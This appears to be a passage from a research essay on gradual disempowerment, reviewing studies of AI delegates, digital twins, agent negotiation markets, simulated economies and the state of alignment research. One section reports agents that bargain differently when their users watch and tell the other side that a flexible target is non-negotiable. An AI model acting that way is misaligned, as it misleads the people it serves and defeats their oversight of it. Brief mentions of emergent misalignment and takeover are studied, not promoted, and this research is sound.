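Delegates also need something to bargain with. A claimant can negotiate over disputed arrears because she has a right to appeal, and an appeal would cost the office money. If the government abolished appeals, even the best delegate would have nothing to offer. Krier admits that nobody can enforce a contract against a government that breaks its word, though he hopes that public records and automated audits would give governments more reason to keep it. In a list of research projects that follows up *Gradual Disempowerment*, Raymond Douglas says he thinks frictionless trade through aligned delegates would greatly reduce many of the dangers he worries about, "but not all of them".

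### Would a delegate do what the person would have done?

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, define a good representative by its results. A delegate doesn't have to use the person's words, as long as the group ends up with an equally good outcome for everyone. They measure how far a set of delegates falls short of this by

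$$\max_{\tau,\,Q}\ \mathcal{L}\big(\mathbb{E}\,Q(\omega_\tau),\ \mathbb{E}\,Q(\tilde{\omega}_\tau)\big)$$

Here τ is a decision procedure, ω is the outcome when people take part themselves, ω̃ is the outcome when delegates replace them, Q is a way of valuing outcomes, and 𝓛 is the size of the gap. The maximum means the delegates must do well under every procedure and valuation considered.

Researchers tested AI delegates on records of 2,290 people who had taken part in the Habermas Machine experiments. Each delegate wrote only a person's critique of the draft group statement, using that person's opinion on the question and what they had written about other questions. When the delegates were language models trained for this task, the revised statements were worth about as much to participants as the originals. Untrained models did significantly worse. Delegates given only a person's demographic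 details were also much worse at predicting what that person would write.

Another model estimated the value of the statements, so no participant confirmed that a delegate had represented them. Outcomes are also a flawed test of delegates, because a procedure that ignores what a person says will produce the same result however badly a delegate represents them. When the researchers replaced only one person, an AI judge rated the final statement about equally close to the original whichever delegate they used, probably because the mediator tends to ignore outlying critiques. Jarrett and colleagues built their delegates for simulation and do not advocate using them in place of accountable humans.

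A more direct test compares the answers of an AI "digital twin" with the person's own. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions. They then asked both the person and the twin new questions, in 19 studies with 164 outcomes. Accuracy is 1 minus the average error divided by the scale's range, so a twin that is off by one point on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83. The correlation between the twins' answers and the people's answers measures how well the twins captured differences between people.

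| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.75 | 0.20 |

Twins given the long questionnaire were not significantly more accurate than twins given the 14 demographic facts. On average, a twin's answers were closer to those of a model that knew nothing about the person than to the person's own. Twins also tended to be more accurate for richer and better-educated people, so they may be less accurate for benefit claimants.

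Newer results are better. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each and also surveyed them. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5. Given the interview and survey, the model matched the person's answers on 72.8 per cent of questions from a long-running survey of American attitudes, compared with 60.4 per cent given only demographic details. People who answered the questions again two weeks later matched their own earlier answers 79.5 per cent of the time, so the extra information closed about two-thirds of the gap between the demographics-only result and people's own consistency. The model's accuracy varied by income and education no more than people's own consistency did.

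Peng and colleagues used many new tasks, whereas Park and colleagues mostly predicted survey answers from other survey answers and an interview. Switching to other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not improve Peng and colleagues' results much. In games with real money, Park and colleagues' model did no better than guessing the average choice for everyone, even with the interviews and surveys. Its average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 for guessing the average and 0.21 for people's own retest. A bargaining delegate has to make choices like these, so good results on opinions don't show that it would bargain as its user would.

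### Errors that don't cancel out

Delegates' voting mistakes are less likely to change the result if they are random than if they all affect one side. Suppose 10,000 claimants vote on whether an official must read every refusal, and 5,200 are in favour. If each delegate has a 10 per cent chance of casting the wrong vote, about 1,000 votes are wrong, but the proposal passes with about 5,160. If only the supporters' delegates make mistakes at that rate, about 520 votes are wrong, and the proposal fails with about 4,680.

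AI delegates could plausibly share a bias that their users don't have. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins, AI models set up to answer as particular people, were more accepting of hiring by algorithm than those people were. Delegates with this bias could vote for more automation than their users want, and no user could detect it from her own delegate's votes. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) therefore compares predicted votes with real ones, both for each person and for whole demographic groups.

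What counts as a faithful vote is also disputed. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) has a language model vote for a person based on a written profile, either following the person's wishes or serving their long-term interests. The two instructions sometimes produce different votes. The choice between them would also matter in company votes, where *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) proposes that AI systems stand in for shareholders. Telling a delegate to serve people's long-term interests gives its developer more room to decide what those interests are.

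### Better models, better deals

In December 2025, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) set up a market for 69 of the company's employees. Claude interviewed each of them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents then negotiated without human involvement. The employees exchanged goods based on one run, in which the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

The researchers also ran three versions of the market in which the deals didn't count. In two of them, each person was randomly given either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. The median price was $12. One broken bicycle sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did, with the same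 seller and buyer both times.

Participants didn't seem to notice the difference. On a scale where 4 is fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Twenty-eight people were represented by Opus in one of the two mixed runs and by Haiku in the other. Seventeen preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them, a split that could easily be due to chance. This was a small group of volunteers trading cheap goods, and people might look more closely at a deal over a salary or a lease.

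A more capable model is not always a better advocate. In the simulated supply-chain negotiations of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed to more even splits than weaker models did, which left more for the seller, so a buyer might prefer a less fair delegate. Still, *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) finds early evidence across several studies that people with weaker agents lose out. As remedies, it discusses a basic agent for everyone and rules that match agents with others of similar ability.

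Matching would not help a benefits claimant, because she can't choose a benefits office with weaker software. Krier proposes a voucher that would pay for a basic agent where fundamental rights are at stake, much as the state pays for public defenders. He expects the cost of agents to fall until it hardly matters, and points out that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. But a negotiating agent, unlike a phone, may have to outperform the other side's to be useful.

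### One more act of delegation

An AI delegate meant to protect people from cumulative delegation also adds to it. If every claimant has one, the office's software and the claimants' delegates could settle thousands of disputes a week with no person involved on either side. Claimants who leave their appeals to AI also stop learning how the rules work.

Whether delegating an appeal to an AI is a loss depends on what each person would have done otherwise. Suppose an office refuses 3,000 claims a week and 300 people appeal on their own. With AI delegates, the other 2,700 could appeal too. The 300 may win more often with a delegate, but they would no longer be making their own appeals. In both groups, a delegate adds to a person's influence only if that person can inspect, correct and dismiss it, and if it doesn't change what they want.

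Inspecting agents is hard because they can behave differently when their users are present. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), agents made significantly smaller concessions in six of seven negotiation games when the user was there. They also presented flexible preferences as fixed. When one user asked for "a strong target, not a hard minimum", the agent told the other side that the target was non-negotiable. Tougher bargaining was only weakly related to better deals. A user who watched a few negotiations would get a misleading idea of the rest, so she would need records of the ones she missed.

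Researchers have only partly tested whether people can correct their AI delegates. Participants in Anthropic's study could give their agents instructions beforehand but couldn't intervene later, and one agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Users' price limits affected prices in the market, but telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference once the researchers accounted for the asking prices people had set.

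Krier relies heavily on users dismissing agents that exploit them, which he expects them to do quickly when switching is very easy. Anthropic's results cast doubt on this, because people who can't tell that they got a worse deal have no reason to switch. The experiment also suggests a remedy. A user could occasionally have a rival company's agent negotiate the same deal in simulation and compare the prices. None of the negotiation experiments described here let people replace their agent.

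They also did not test whether a delegate changes what its user wants. Krier wants delegates to learn people's values through long conversations and keep up as those values change, but the conversations themselves could cause the change. In another of his examples, a health insurer offers a discount to customers who let their own agents discourage them from buying sugary food. Customers who accept have delegates that steer them for the insurer's benefit as well as their own. Douglas argues more broadly that institutions largely shape what people want and vote for. If so, efficient bargaining would satisfy wants that the institutions had helped to create.

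Researchers could test this by recording people's preferences, giving delegates to a random half of the participants, and asking everyone again a year later. They would need the group without delegates for comparison because people's answers change anyway, as Park and colleagues found after only two weeks.

### What people will give up for speed

Delegates don't need legal protection to spread, since people will want better deals for less work. *The Coasean Singularity*, a chapter by economists, predicts that users will weigh the quality of a delegate's decisions against the effort it saves them. Human checks on delegates are more vulnerable because they take time. If a delegate makes 200 small bargains a day and its user spends 30 seconds approving each, she needs an hour and 40 minutes. Reviewing a random ten afterwards would take her five minutes, but the deals would already have been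 made.

A person who insists on approving every offer may lose a flat to someone whose delegate can accept at once. A law could remove that disadvantage by making every important deal provisional for two days. Consumers in the EU already have 14 days to cancel most online purchases.

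## Modelling whole societies of people and AI systems

Delegates, firms and agencies would all adapt to a single rule change such as a cooling-off period, so researchers need a model of how people and institutions change each other to predict its effects. Kulveit and colleagues call for this research, which they call system-wide alignment. It is the vaguest of their four kinds of remedy.

In his May 2025 list of research projects, Raymond Douglas summarises the aim as aligning civilisation before it stops needing people. Institutions shape what people want, and a healthy democracy needs a constitution, elections and citizens who want both. Douglas therefore thinks two simple views each miss half of the problem: that people are the civilisation and so can't lose control of it, and that individuals just need more power, for instance through stronger democracy. He would like a theory precise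 enough to explain why the US Constitution doesn't lead to centralised power. He expects this to be extremely hard and guesses that people may have to wait for advanced AI to work it out. He also warns that a solution might set off a scramble for power.

### Agents made of agents

Researchers call the missing theory "hierarchical agency". *Hierarchical Agency*, Kulveit's edited conversation with Claude, describes "superagents" made up of smaller agents, as a company is made up of departments and staff. Kulveit counts a group as an agent if treating it as one helps to predict what it does. In the conversation, a corporation often passes this test, but a random crowd fails because it is easier to predict from individual behaviour.

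Kulveit wants mathematics that describes the whole and its parts with the same kind of object and allows them to hold different beliefs and have goals about each other, as when a company wants its staff to be more loyal. Mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for auctions and similar institutions, doesn't meet the first requirement because it treats people as agents and institutions as rules. Kulveit sees more promise in active inference, a theory from neuroscience that represents goals and beliefs as roughly the same thing. Ideally, the theory could also express whether the whole is kind to its members.

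A commenter under Kulveit's essay was not convinced that the hierarchy matters much, but offered a test of whether a group has a single intention. A choice is intentional if some combination of beliefs and goals would make it the one best choice. Suppose two officials each toss a coin to decide a claim. Each could have a good reason to do so, such as believing that an opponent anticipates her choices. But no single decision-maker would need two independent coin tosses, since some fixed pair of decisions would always do at least as well. By this test, the pair has no intention even though each official has one.

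Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, work out another part of the theory. They represent an agent as a set of probabilities for possible outcomes, where a high probability means that the agent both expects the outcome and favours it. The group's probabilities come from multiplying those of its members:

$$P(o) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_i P_i(o)^{\beta_i}$$

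Here βᵢ is the weight of member i, the weights sum to 1, and Z makes the group's probabilities sum to 1. Member i gains by joining if the average of log Pᵢ is higher under the group's probabilities than under its own.

Suppose two committee members both give option C a probability of 80 per cent. One gives A 19 per cent and B 1 per cent, and the other does the reverse. With equal weights, the group gives C 90 per cent and the other two about 5 per cent each, and both members gain. (This example does not come from Lee and colleagues.) If there are only two options, two members who disagree can't both gain, because the group's view lies between theirs. If the group simply averages its members' probabilities, no member can gain without another losing, however many options there are. Lee and colleagues also point out that an agent may gain from joining a group while one of its parts loses.

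The theory is applied to neural networks, where treating predictions as preferences makes some sense because training rewards accurate prediction. This makes less sense for people, since a claimant may expect a refusal without wanting one. The theory also measures whether members benefit from the group, which is different from whether they can change what it does.

### Full-stack alignment

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) starts from values instead of agents. The "stack" runs from individual users through AI systems and companies to markets and governments. A user's wish for meaningful connection becomes engagement in a recommendation system, daily active users in the company's reports and quarterly revenue in the market. At the benefits office, a claimant's wish for a fair hearing could similarly become a processed claim, then an error rate, then a cost per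 claim.

Edelman and colleagues attribute much of this loss to how institutions and AI systems represent values. Preferences record what someone chose but not why, so compulsive scrolling can look the same as a wish for company. Written principles leave too much open. For example, an instruction to be helpful doesn't settle whether an AI system should give a student the answers to a take-home exam, refuse, or explain the ideas.

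Their alternative is "thick models of value", which restrict what counts as a value and record how values relate to each other. In such a model, a value might have to be part of living well and not just a means to something else, be linked to a real moral situation or social practice, or be useful from many points of view. Or a new value might count only if it improves on an old one, for example by correcting an omission.

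The most developed example is Moral Graph Elicitation, which three of the co-authors, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, published in 2024. A language model interviews people about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to when deciding and records the answer as a value. People who at first wanted to quote the Bible against abortion came to focus on questions such as whether she could consult mentors with more life experience. Participants then judge whether someone who moved from one value to another in that situation would become wiser. These judgements form a graph, from which an algorithm picks the values that people consider wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent agreed that the process and the result were fair, even if their own value did not win.

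That study examined one chatbot's answers. The programme for institutions is still only an outline, and Edelman and colleagues list "still mostly theoretical" among the problems of thick models. Their most specific economic proposal is an AI intermediary that negotiates for thousands of customers and pays suppliers according to how much they improve customers' lives, by the customers' own values. For example, a gym would earn more if its members stayed healthy and energetic, whatever it charged for membership. Suppliers would have a reason to cooperate because the intermediary controls the money, but Edelman and colleagues leave open how to measure these improvements without suppliers manipulating the results. They also propose AI representatives that negotiate with companies in real time for the people a project affects, but leave open how these representatives could stay legitimate while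 acting too fast for human oversight.

The filter on values could also work against the people it is meant to serve. Edelman and colleagues give "acquiring wealth" as an example of a criterion to exclude, because it is only a means to other things. If a claimant mainly wants her money, the interview might instead record a wish for dignity, which the office could satisfy by wording its refusal more kindly. Heitzig, a co-author, avoids this problem in his human-power metric by not asking what people value.

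### Simulated markets and towns

Simulations can explore questions that no theory covers yet. Douglas suggests letting hundreds of AI agents interact to see which ideas spread and whether groups can escape bad but stable situations.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tested how competition affects AI agents that don't know they are competing. In each run, 20 agents answered arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. All used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their written instructions. Agents started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 per answer. In one market they paid a fine for each wrong answer, and in another they paid for every token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, a language model created a replacement by rewriting the instructions of one of the five most profitable agents. In a control condition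 without money, the researchers replaced two random agents each round.

| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fine of 500 per wrong answer | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Charge of 1 per token | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Control | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

The charge on tokens destroyed accuracy even though that market did not penalise accurate answers. Agents that worked through the problem used more tokens and went bankrupt, while the survivors had instructions such as "You are a silent calculator". Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote their instructions knew the payment rule. The improvement in the control condition was not statistically significant, but it suggests that rewriting alone may favour careful answers. If so, the token charge had to overcome that tendency.

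A contractor for the benefits office could get the same result by repeatedly keeping the version of its software that was cheapest to run. Testing the original version would not reveal the problem. But the strength of the effect depends on the rules the researchers chose. An agent that wrote the starting average number of tokens would go bankrupt in its fifth round, and customers had to pay even for wrong answers. Pilgrim and colleagues accept that bad agents are less likely to survive where customers check the work, and expect more trouble where the work can't be checked or nobody checks it.

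Changing the underlying model can reverse a simulation's result. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had agents play a game in which they could donate resources to each other. After each of ten generations, the better-scoring half survived and advised the newcomers. According to Pilgrim and colleagues, cooperation rose among agents that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those that used GPT-4o, and did not rise reliably with Gemini 1.5. The starting strategies also affected the outcome. The experiment had no control without selection, so some of the change might be due to how the models rewrite strategies.

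Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, simulated a much more detailed world, a copy of a lakeside district of Pokhara, Nepal, with 762 businesses. In it, 100 agents worked, shopped and set prices for up to 26 simulated weeks. When tourists arrived at 12 times the lowest rate, business revenue was 4.6 times as high, but wages were only 3 per cent higher, an increase that could be due to chance. Wages fell from 90 to 20 per cent of revenue.

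This is weak evidence that owners will capture the gains from an AI economy, because agents set a price in only about 18 of some 28,000 actions per run, and the researchers did not test whether reminding owners that they could raise wages would change the result. When they replaced the Qwen model behind the agents with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, median wealth fell by 23 per cent, and the number of agents moving between fifths of the wealth distribution rose by 62 per cent. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on the economy, though they tested this with only six pairs of runs.

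The length of a run also affected the results. After two weeks, agents' wealth ranking was almost the same as at the start (a correlation of 0.96). The correlation fell to 0.83 after 12 weeks and 0.75 after 26, although only one run lasted 26 weeks. Stopping after two weeks would have made the ranking look more stable than it was.

Other simulations examine conventions. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) uses a version of the "naming game" in which two neighbouring agents each choose one of ten letters, gaining 100 points if they match and losing 50 if they don't. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), reports that a population can settle on one convention through local interactions, even when each agent looks unbiased by itself, and that a committed minority can later overturn it. Testing agents one at a time could therefore miss a bias that appears only in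 a group. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) cautions that matching behaviour alone doesn't establish that agents share a norm.

### What a simulation would have to predict

Simulated agents are often poor substitutes for people. Regmi and colleagues gave 5,000 rupees to 20 randomly chosen agents in a simulated town. After 13 days, the agents had spent 3 to 4 per cent of the money, whereas human households typically spend 20 to 50 per cent of a windfall. A government that used this simulation to plan a cash benefit would badly underestimate how much of it people would spend.

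*SocioVerse2* (2026) describes the useful check of having language-model agents reproduce well-known simulations of traffic, markets and segregated neighbourhoods before applying the agents to policy questions. But those older simulations follow simple rules that researchers wrote, so matching them doesn't show that the agents match a real society.

Results about AI agents should carry over better to settings where the real actors are also AI agents. Pilgrim and colleagues' market is artificial, but it tests a model that companies use, and a company could repeat the experiment with its own software. It would have to repeat the experiment for every new model, because the results depend heavily on the model.

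None of the three main simulations could predict a real shift of influence from people to AI systems, because their populations contain only AI agents. *Socio-Economic Model of AI Agents* (2025) includes both human workers and AI agents, in five models that range from purely human work to AI as an independent producer. But it measures their output, which could rise even if the workers lost all influence. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) comes closer to Douglas's question about wholes and parts. It simulates groups whose members treat a language model as an authority, to study how beliefs might become fixed as members and model influence each other.

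Policymakers could reasonably change a policy because of a simulation if several models produced the same prediction and it then came true. Suppose a ministry could pay contractors per claim or fine them for each mistake that an appeal reveals. Researchers could simulate both contracts with five different models and publish how many files they expect officials to be reading after a year. The ministry would then try each contract in randomly chosen regions. If the prediction was right, the ministry would have some reason to trust the simulation's prediction about a third contract. If the five models disagreed, the ministry would know not to rely on any of them.

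### Forecasting from 1930

Testing forecasting methods on past events is quicker than waiting a year for the results of a pilot. In his August 2025 interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud said that he and a few others, including Alec Radford, one of the creators of GPT, were trying to train a language model only on text written before 1930. They planned to measure the probability the model assigned to real headlines from 1940, then adjust the prompts and supporting software until its forecasts improved. They could then use the same prompts and software with a model trained on text up to 2025 to forecast 2035. Models with cut-offs in 1940 and 1950 would provide more tests.

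The method suits gradual disempowerment because nobody has to choose an indicator in advance. Duvenaud doubts that the share of people with jobs is necessarily the right thing to forecast. A model can instead generate a future headline or a future leader's Wikipedia page. He also considers simulated villages and small economies a promising new tool, though still "ridiculously oversimplified".

Back-testing also has limits. If even a few later documents slip into the training text, the model's apparent predictions may come from those documents. Far less text survives from before 1930 than from before 2025, so prompts that help the weaker historical model may not help a modern one. There is also only one history to test against, so researchers who keep adjusting their prompts to fit the 1940s may end up with a method that works only for that decade. They would need to set aside some decades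 or countries for a final test.

Most governments also needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers as much in 1940 as they had in 1930. A method could forecast those years well and still fail once governments no longer depended on their people. Rentier states would be a closer test, because their governments depend less on taxing their people. Kuwait and Saudi Arabia both struck oil in 1938, so researchers could use the 1930 model to forecast how power in each would shift once the government had oil money, if enough had been written about them by 1930.

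## Why so little technical research addresses cumulative delegation

A few simulations, some early theory and a plan to test forecasts on the past are little research for a problem that affects a whole society. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* (2025), a project of Arb Research, allows a comparison with the rest of the field. It sorts about 800 links into research agendas and briefly describes each one. Excluding entries for individual AI companies, it lists 74 agendas with 772 papers, posts and other outputs, some of which may appear under more than one agenda.

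The number that concern cumulative delegation depends on the counting rule.

| An agenda counts if its description covers | Agendas | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions, economies or cultures as things to align | 1 | 13 (1.7%) |
| Any of these, or aligning AI with human institutions, civic deliberation or the variety of human values | 4 | 38 (4.9%) |
| Any of these, or how several AI systems behave together | 6 | 62 (8.0%) |

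Only the "Aligning what?" agenda meets the strictest rule, and even its description includes drives within a single AI system. By contrast, 57 outputs are about attacking current models to see what they do, and 44 are about sparse coding, a method for finding recognisable concepts inside a model.

These numbers are rough. The organisers spent only about two hours on each entry, and a commenter from the company AE Studio complained that the three titles listed for its work looked as if a language model had made them up. A few bad entries would hardly change the totals. The scope is a bigger limitation, because the organisers leave out policy, standards, and "resilience and indirect risk", and so would probably exclude most work on agent identifiers and RAND's coalition model. The count therefore shows that cumulative delegation is a small part of what the field calls technical safety, but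 it misses relevant research elsewhere.

Money is harder to compare because the organisers don't collect funding totals. They estimate that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff, mostly at AI companies, work on adjusting models by optimising their output. If each of the 13 outputs under "Aligning what?" took five people a full year, that would be 65 people, about an eighth as many.

### How experts rank the risk

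Researchers might neglect cumulative delegation because they think other risks are worse. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. It was a Delphi survey, so the experts could revise their answers over three rounds, held between September and November 2025. One of the risks was "loss of human agency and autonomy", which includes people delegating key decisions to AI. It ranked outside the top five for both severity and concern.

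| Rank | Expected severity over five years (1–5) | Share of experts naming it a top-three concern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dangerous capabilities (3.49) | Weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%) |
| 2 | Competitive dynamics (3.49) | Power centralisation (23.5%) |
| 3 | Weapons and cyberattacks (3.49) | Disinformation and influence (22.1%) |
| 4 | Power centralisation (3.47) | Loss of consensus reality (21.6%) |
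| 5 | False information (3.44) | Dangerous capabilities (21.6%) |

On average, the experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and companies made pragmatic efforts to prevent it. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or the global collapse of democracy. These experts agreed to answer a long survey about AI risk, so they may be more worried than others in their field.

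The survey's design is also biased against slow processes. Five years is a short time for institutions to stop needing people, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find it easier to imagine a security disaster than a gradual social change.

The categories also divide cumulative delegation into parts. At the benefits office, officials who stop checking the software would come under "overreliance and unsafe use", and claimants who lose their say under "loss of human agency". One software supplier's power over three agencies would be "power centralisation". Pressure from a cheaper contractor resembles "competitive dynamics", although that category covers only races between AI developers or states. Experts rated power centralisation and competitive dynamics among the five most severe risks, so a lack of concern can't fully explain the shortage of research.

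### Problems that fit in an experiment

Research spreads quickly when one person can test an idea on one model. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* lists 17 outputs on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow antisocial task makes it behave badly in general. The review's organisers call emergent misalignment a new agenda that "quickly led to a stream of exciting work". A researcher can run such an experiment with a model, some training data and a set of test questions.

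Researchers would need years of access to the benefits office, the housing agency and the tax authority to test whether the three have together escaped public control. They would also need to know what the public wants and what the agencies would have done if the public had wanted something else. David Duvenaud told Wiblin that this is why claims about people losing their levers of power are still very vague. The review's organisers admit that it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems researchers can already write papers about.

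Difficulty is only part of the explanation. The same review lists 65 outputs under nine theoretical agendas, on subjects such as what an agent is and whether different minds form the same concepts. These questions have no obvious score either, yet the review lists five times as many outputs for them as for "Aligning what?". Some questions about cumulative delegation are also fairly manageable. Raymond Douglas estimated that a bright, motivated undergraduate could make useful progress in 10 to 20 hours on many of the research projects he listed.

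Another obstacle is that the problem needs people from other disciplines. Duvenaud is a computer scientist and calls himself an amateur in sociology, history and economics. He told Wiblin that he hoped an "insultingly naive" analysis would provoke specialists to produce a better one. He complains that most economists still build models in which machines complement human workers and never replace them. Wiblin described the ideas as a "beta version", and Duvenaud agreed that sorting strong effects from weak ones should come first.

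### Who would pay for it

Saeri and colleagues point out that a developer who slows down to invest in safety bears the cost alone while everyone shares the benefit. Research on limiting delegation could also reduce sales. One commenter under Douglas's list argued that much of AI's commercial value comes from replacing people, and that automating 90 per cent of a task captures almost none of that value. A benefits office whose software handled nine steps out of ten would still have to employ someone for the tenth.

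AI companies have still paid for some relevant studies. Anthropic examined its users' conversations and tested how programmers learn with AI, and Google DeepMind researchers built the Habermas Machine. But studying its users need not reduce a company's sales, and the results may improve its products. It is harder to persuade managers to fund research that might lead customers to buy less automation.

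Commercial incentives should matter less at universities and public agencies, which don't sell AI. These incentives can still influence academics indirectly, because companies control much of the data and can withhold it, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's report.

Secrecy is a good explanation for the lack of measurements but a poor one for the lack of theory. Douer and Meyer needed only students and a screen for their laboratory experiments, and Pilgrim and colleagues ran their market on a model that anyone can pay to use. The benefits office owns the record of its decisions, so a university could ask for access without involving an AI company, although it might need help finding out which model the software runs on.

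### Leaving it to policymakers

Saeri and colleagues cite Kulveit and colleagues' argument that power is widely distributed because institutions need people. They conclude that technical safeguards on models can't resolve such structural problems, which are matters for competition policy, labour protection and governance rather than for developers' safety teams. The team's own summary, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, more cautiously suggests that guardrails on models may not be enough alone and that policy may have to work "alongside technical solutions".

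Technical researchers can contribute mainly through work other than safeguards on models. For example, enforcing a law that requires attentive reviewers requires a way to test their attention, and a regulator who wants to know how many agencies depend on one model needs records of which model each agency uses. The survey didn't ask experts which measures would work, so the conclusion about structural problems is the researchers' interpretation rather than a finding.

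Legislators can also leave the problem to researchers, and each group then has an excuse for doing nothing. A minister may reasonably refuse to set a minimum level of human influence until somebody can measure it, while researchers wait for a law requiring agencies to collect the data.

### Leaving it until later

Some people expect aligned AI to do this research better than humans can. Douglas guesses that the hardest part, a theory of how institutions and people shape each other, may have to wait for such systems. The strategy is already common elsewhere in the field. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* lists five agendas and 25 outputs on using AI to supervise or explain other AI, under the heading "Make AI solve it".

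Waiting makes sense for a theorem, which will be just as true in ten years, but less sense for measurements, which may no longer be possible by then. If the benefits office never records how its hundred officials decided claims, no future AI system can recover what they would have done with next year's cases. Duvenaud also says that societies need better forecasting and coordination before it becomes obvious that human judgement no longer adds anything, because people may have lost their influence by then.

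A stronger reason to delay work on cumulative delegation is that misaligned systems could do enormous damage first. Duvenaud, who used to lead a team at Anthropic that tested models for alignment, told Wiblin that conventional research on loss of control is still "massively underinvested in". He thinks research on how to align a civilisation gets even less investment relative to its importance, but that progress on it is "way harder". In the future he considers most likely, people gradually lose some influence, and then alignment fails or a faster takeover happens. A researcher who agreed with him could sensibly work on alignment.

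Gradual disempowerment may also feel pleasant for a long time, and few funders will treat a problem as urgent while most people's lives are improving. Duvenaud expects cheaper goods and better services at first, and possibly a long period in which people live comfortably while the machine economy grows around them. He expects the frightening part to come when people must compete with machines for something scarce, such as land or energy.

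But the experts' ratings only weakly support putting single systems first. They gave competition between developers the same severity score as dangerous capabilities. They also thought pragmatic efforts would cut the chance of competition leading to catastrophe from 17 to 7 per cent, a larger proportional fall than for dangerous capabilities (from 22 to 12 per cent). They evidently thought problems between organisations could be reduced, though each expert may have imagined different efforts.

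Commercial incentives and the lack of agreed definitions probably explain most of the shortage of research. Companies employ many of the people who could do this work but have little reason to assign them to it, and independent researchers have no standard problem to start from. Both groups can also justify working on alignment instead, because it is urgent.

### Doubts about the problem itself

Some researchers stay away because they aren't convinced there is a well-defined problem. One commenter on Douglas's list wrote that they couldn't form a coherent picture of gradual disempowerment that made sense to them and matched the original paper, but said they might be missing something. They objected mainly to Douglas's proposal to build AI that complements people instead of replacing them. They argued that full automation would soon arrive anyway, and that the best way to make people more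 productive is to make AI more capable in general, which also speeds up the replacement of people.

Douglas agreed that full automation will probably come by default. He argued that the period in which people with AI outperform AI alone should start earlier and end later, because it is especially valuable as time to prepare. He also thinks that many developers aim for fully autonomous agents because that target is easy to define, and that better-specified alternatives would draw some of them away. The commenter replied that useful assistants attract more investment to AI as a whole, and that any delay would be small. Douglas attributed their remaining disagreement to deeper assumptions, including how much weight to give AI's effects on society.

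The commenter has the stronger argument about delay, since Anthropic already uses Claude to automate a growing share of its own research. But most of the proposals don't depend on slowing automation. An activity record, for example, shows who made a decision regardless of when full automation arrives. The complaint about coherence is more serious, because researchers can't test whether disempowerment is happening unless they agree on what counts as disempowerment.

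Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks the scenarios are clear enough but too simple. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, published in August 2026, he examines Kulveit and colleagues' account and a similar one by Kasirzadeh. He argues that every feedback loop in these accounts makes matters worse. He also objects that the people in them mostly watch as they lose control of their institutions, whereas real societies notice what is happening, argue about it and organise.

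At the benefits office, such a brake might be a protest by wrongly refused claimants that lasts until the minister rehires thirty officials, or a union that blocks the cut from fifty officials to ten. Jedlička's own examples include the Luddites, who smashed textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the American screenwriters who demanded rules on AI in 2023. He also expects countries to take different paths, with the European Union's labour protections perhaps cushioning job losses better than American institutions would. Early choices can also last, as when the Gauge Act of 1846 settled a dispute over the width of British railway tracks.

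Jedlička is right that a model that leaves out resistance can't predict how far delegation will go. But he doesn't estimate how strong resistance would be, and he concedes that the Luddites' direct impact was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues do mention revolt, but assume that security forces with AI would contain it. Duvenaud gives resistance a larger role. He argues that if a third of the population had no job and plenty of time to protest, governments would restrict protest because it worked so well. Resistance could then speed up the loss of influence. Early choices that last can also make matters worse, since an office that has dismissed 98 officials can't easily reverse that decision.

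His critique suggests a field study rather than a simulation. Researchers could follow benefits offices that buy the same software in countries with different labour laws, and record where each office stops delegating and why. This would produce evidence about what limits delegation as well as what drives it, but it would take years and a team that included sociologists.

### The same work under other names

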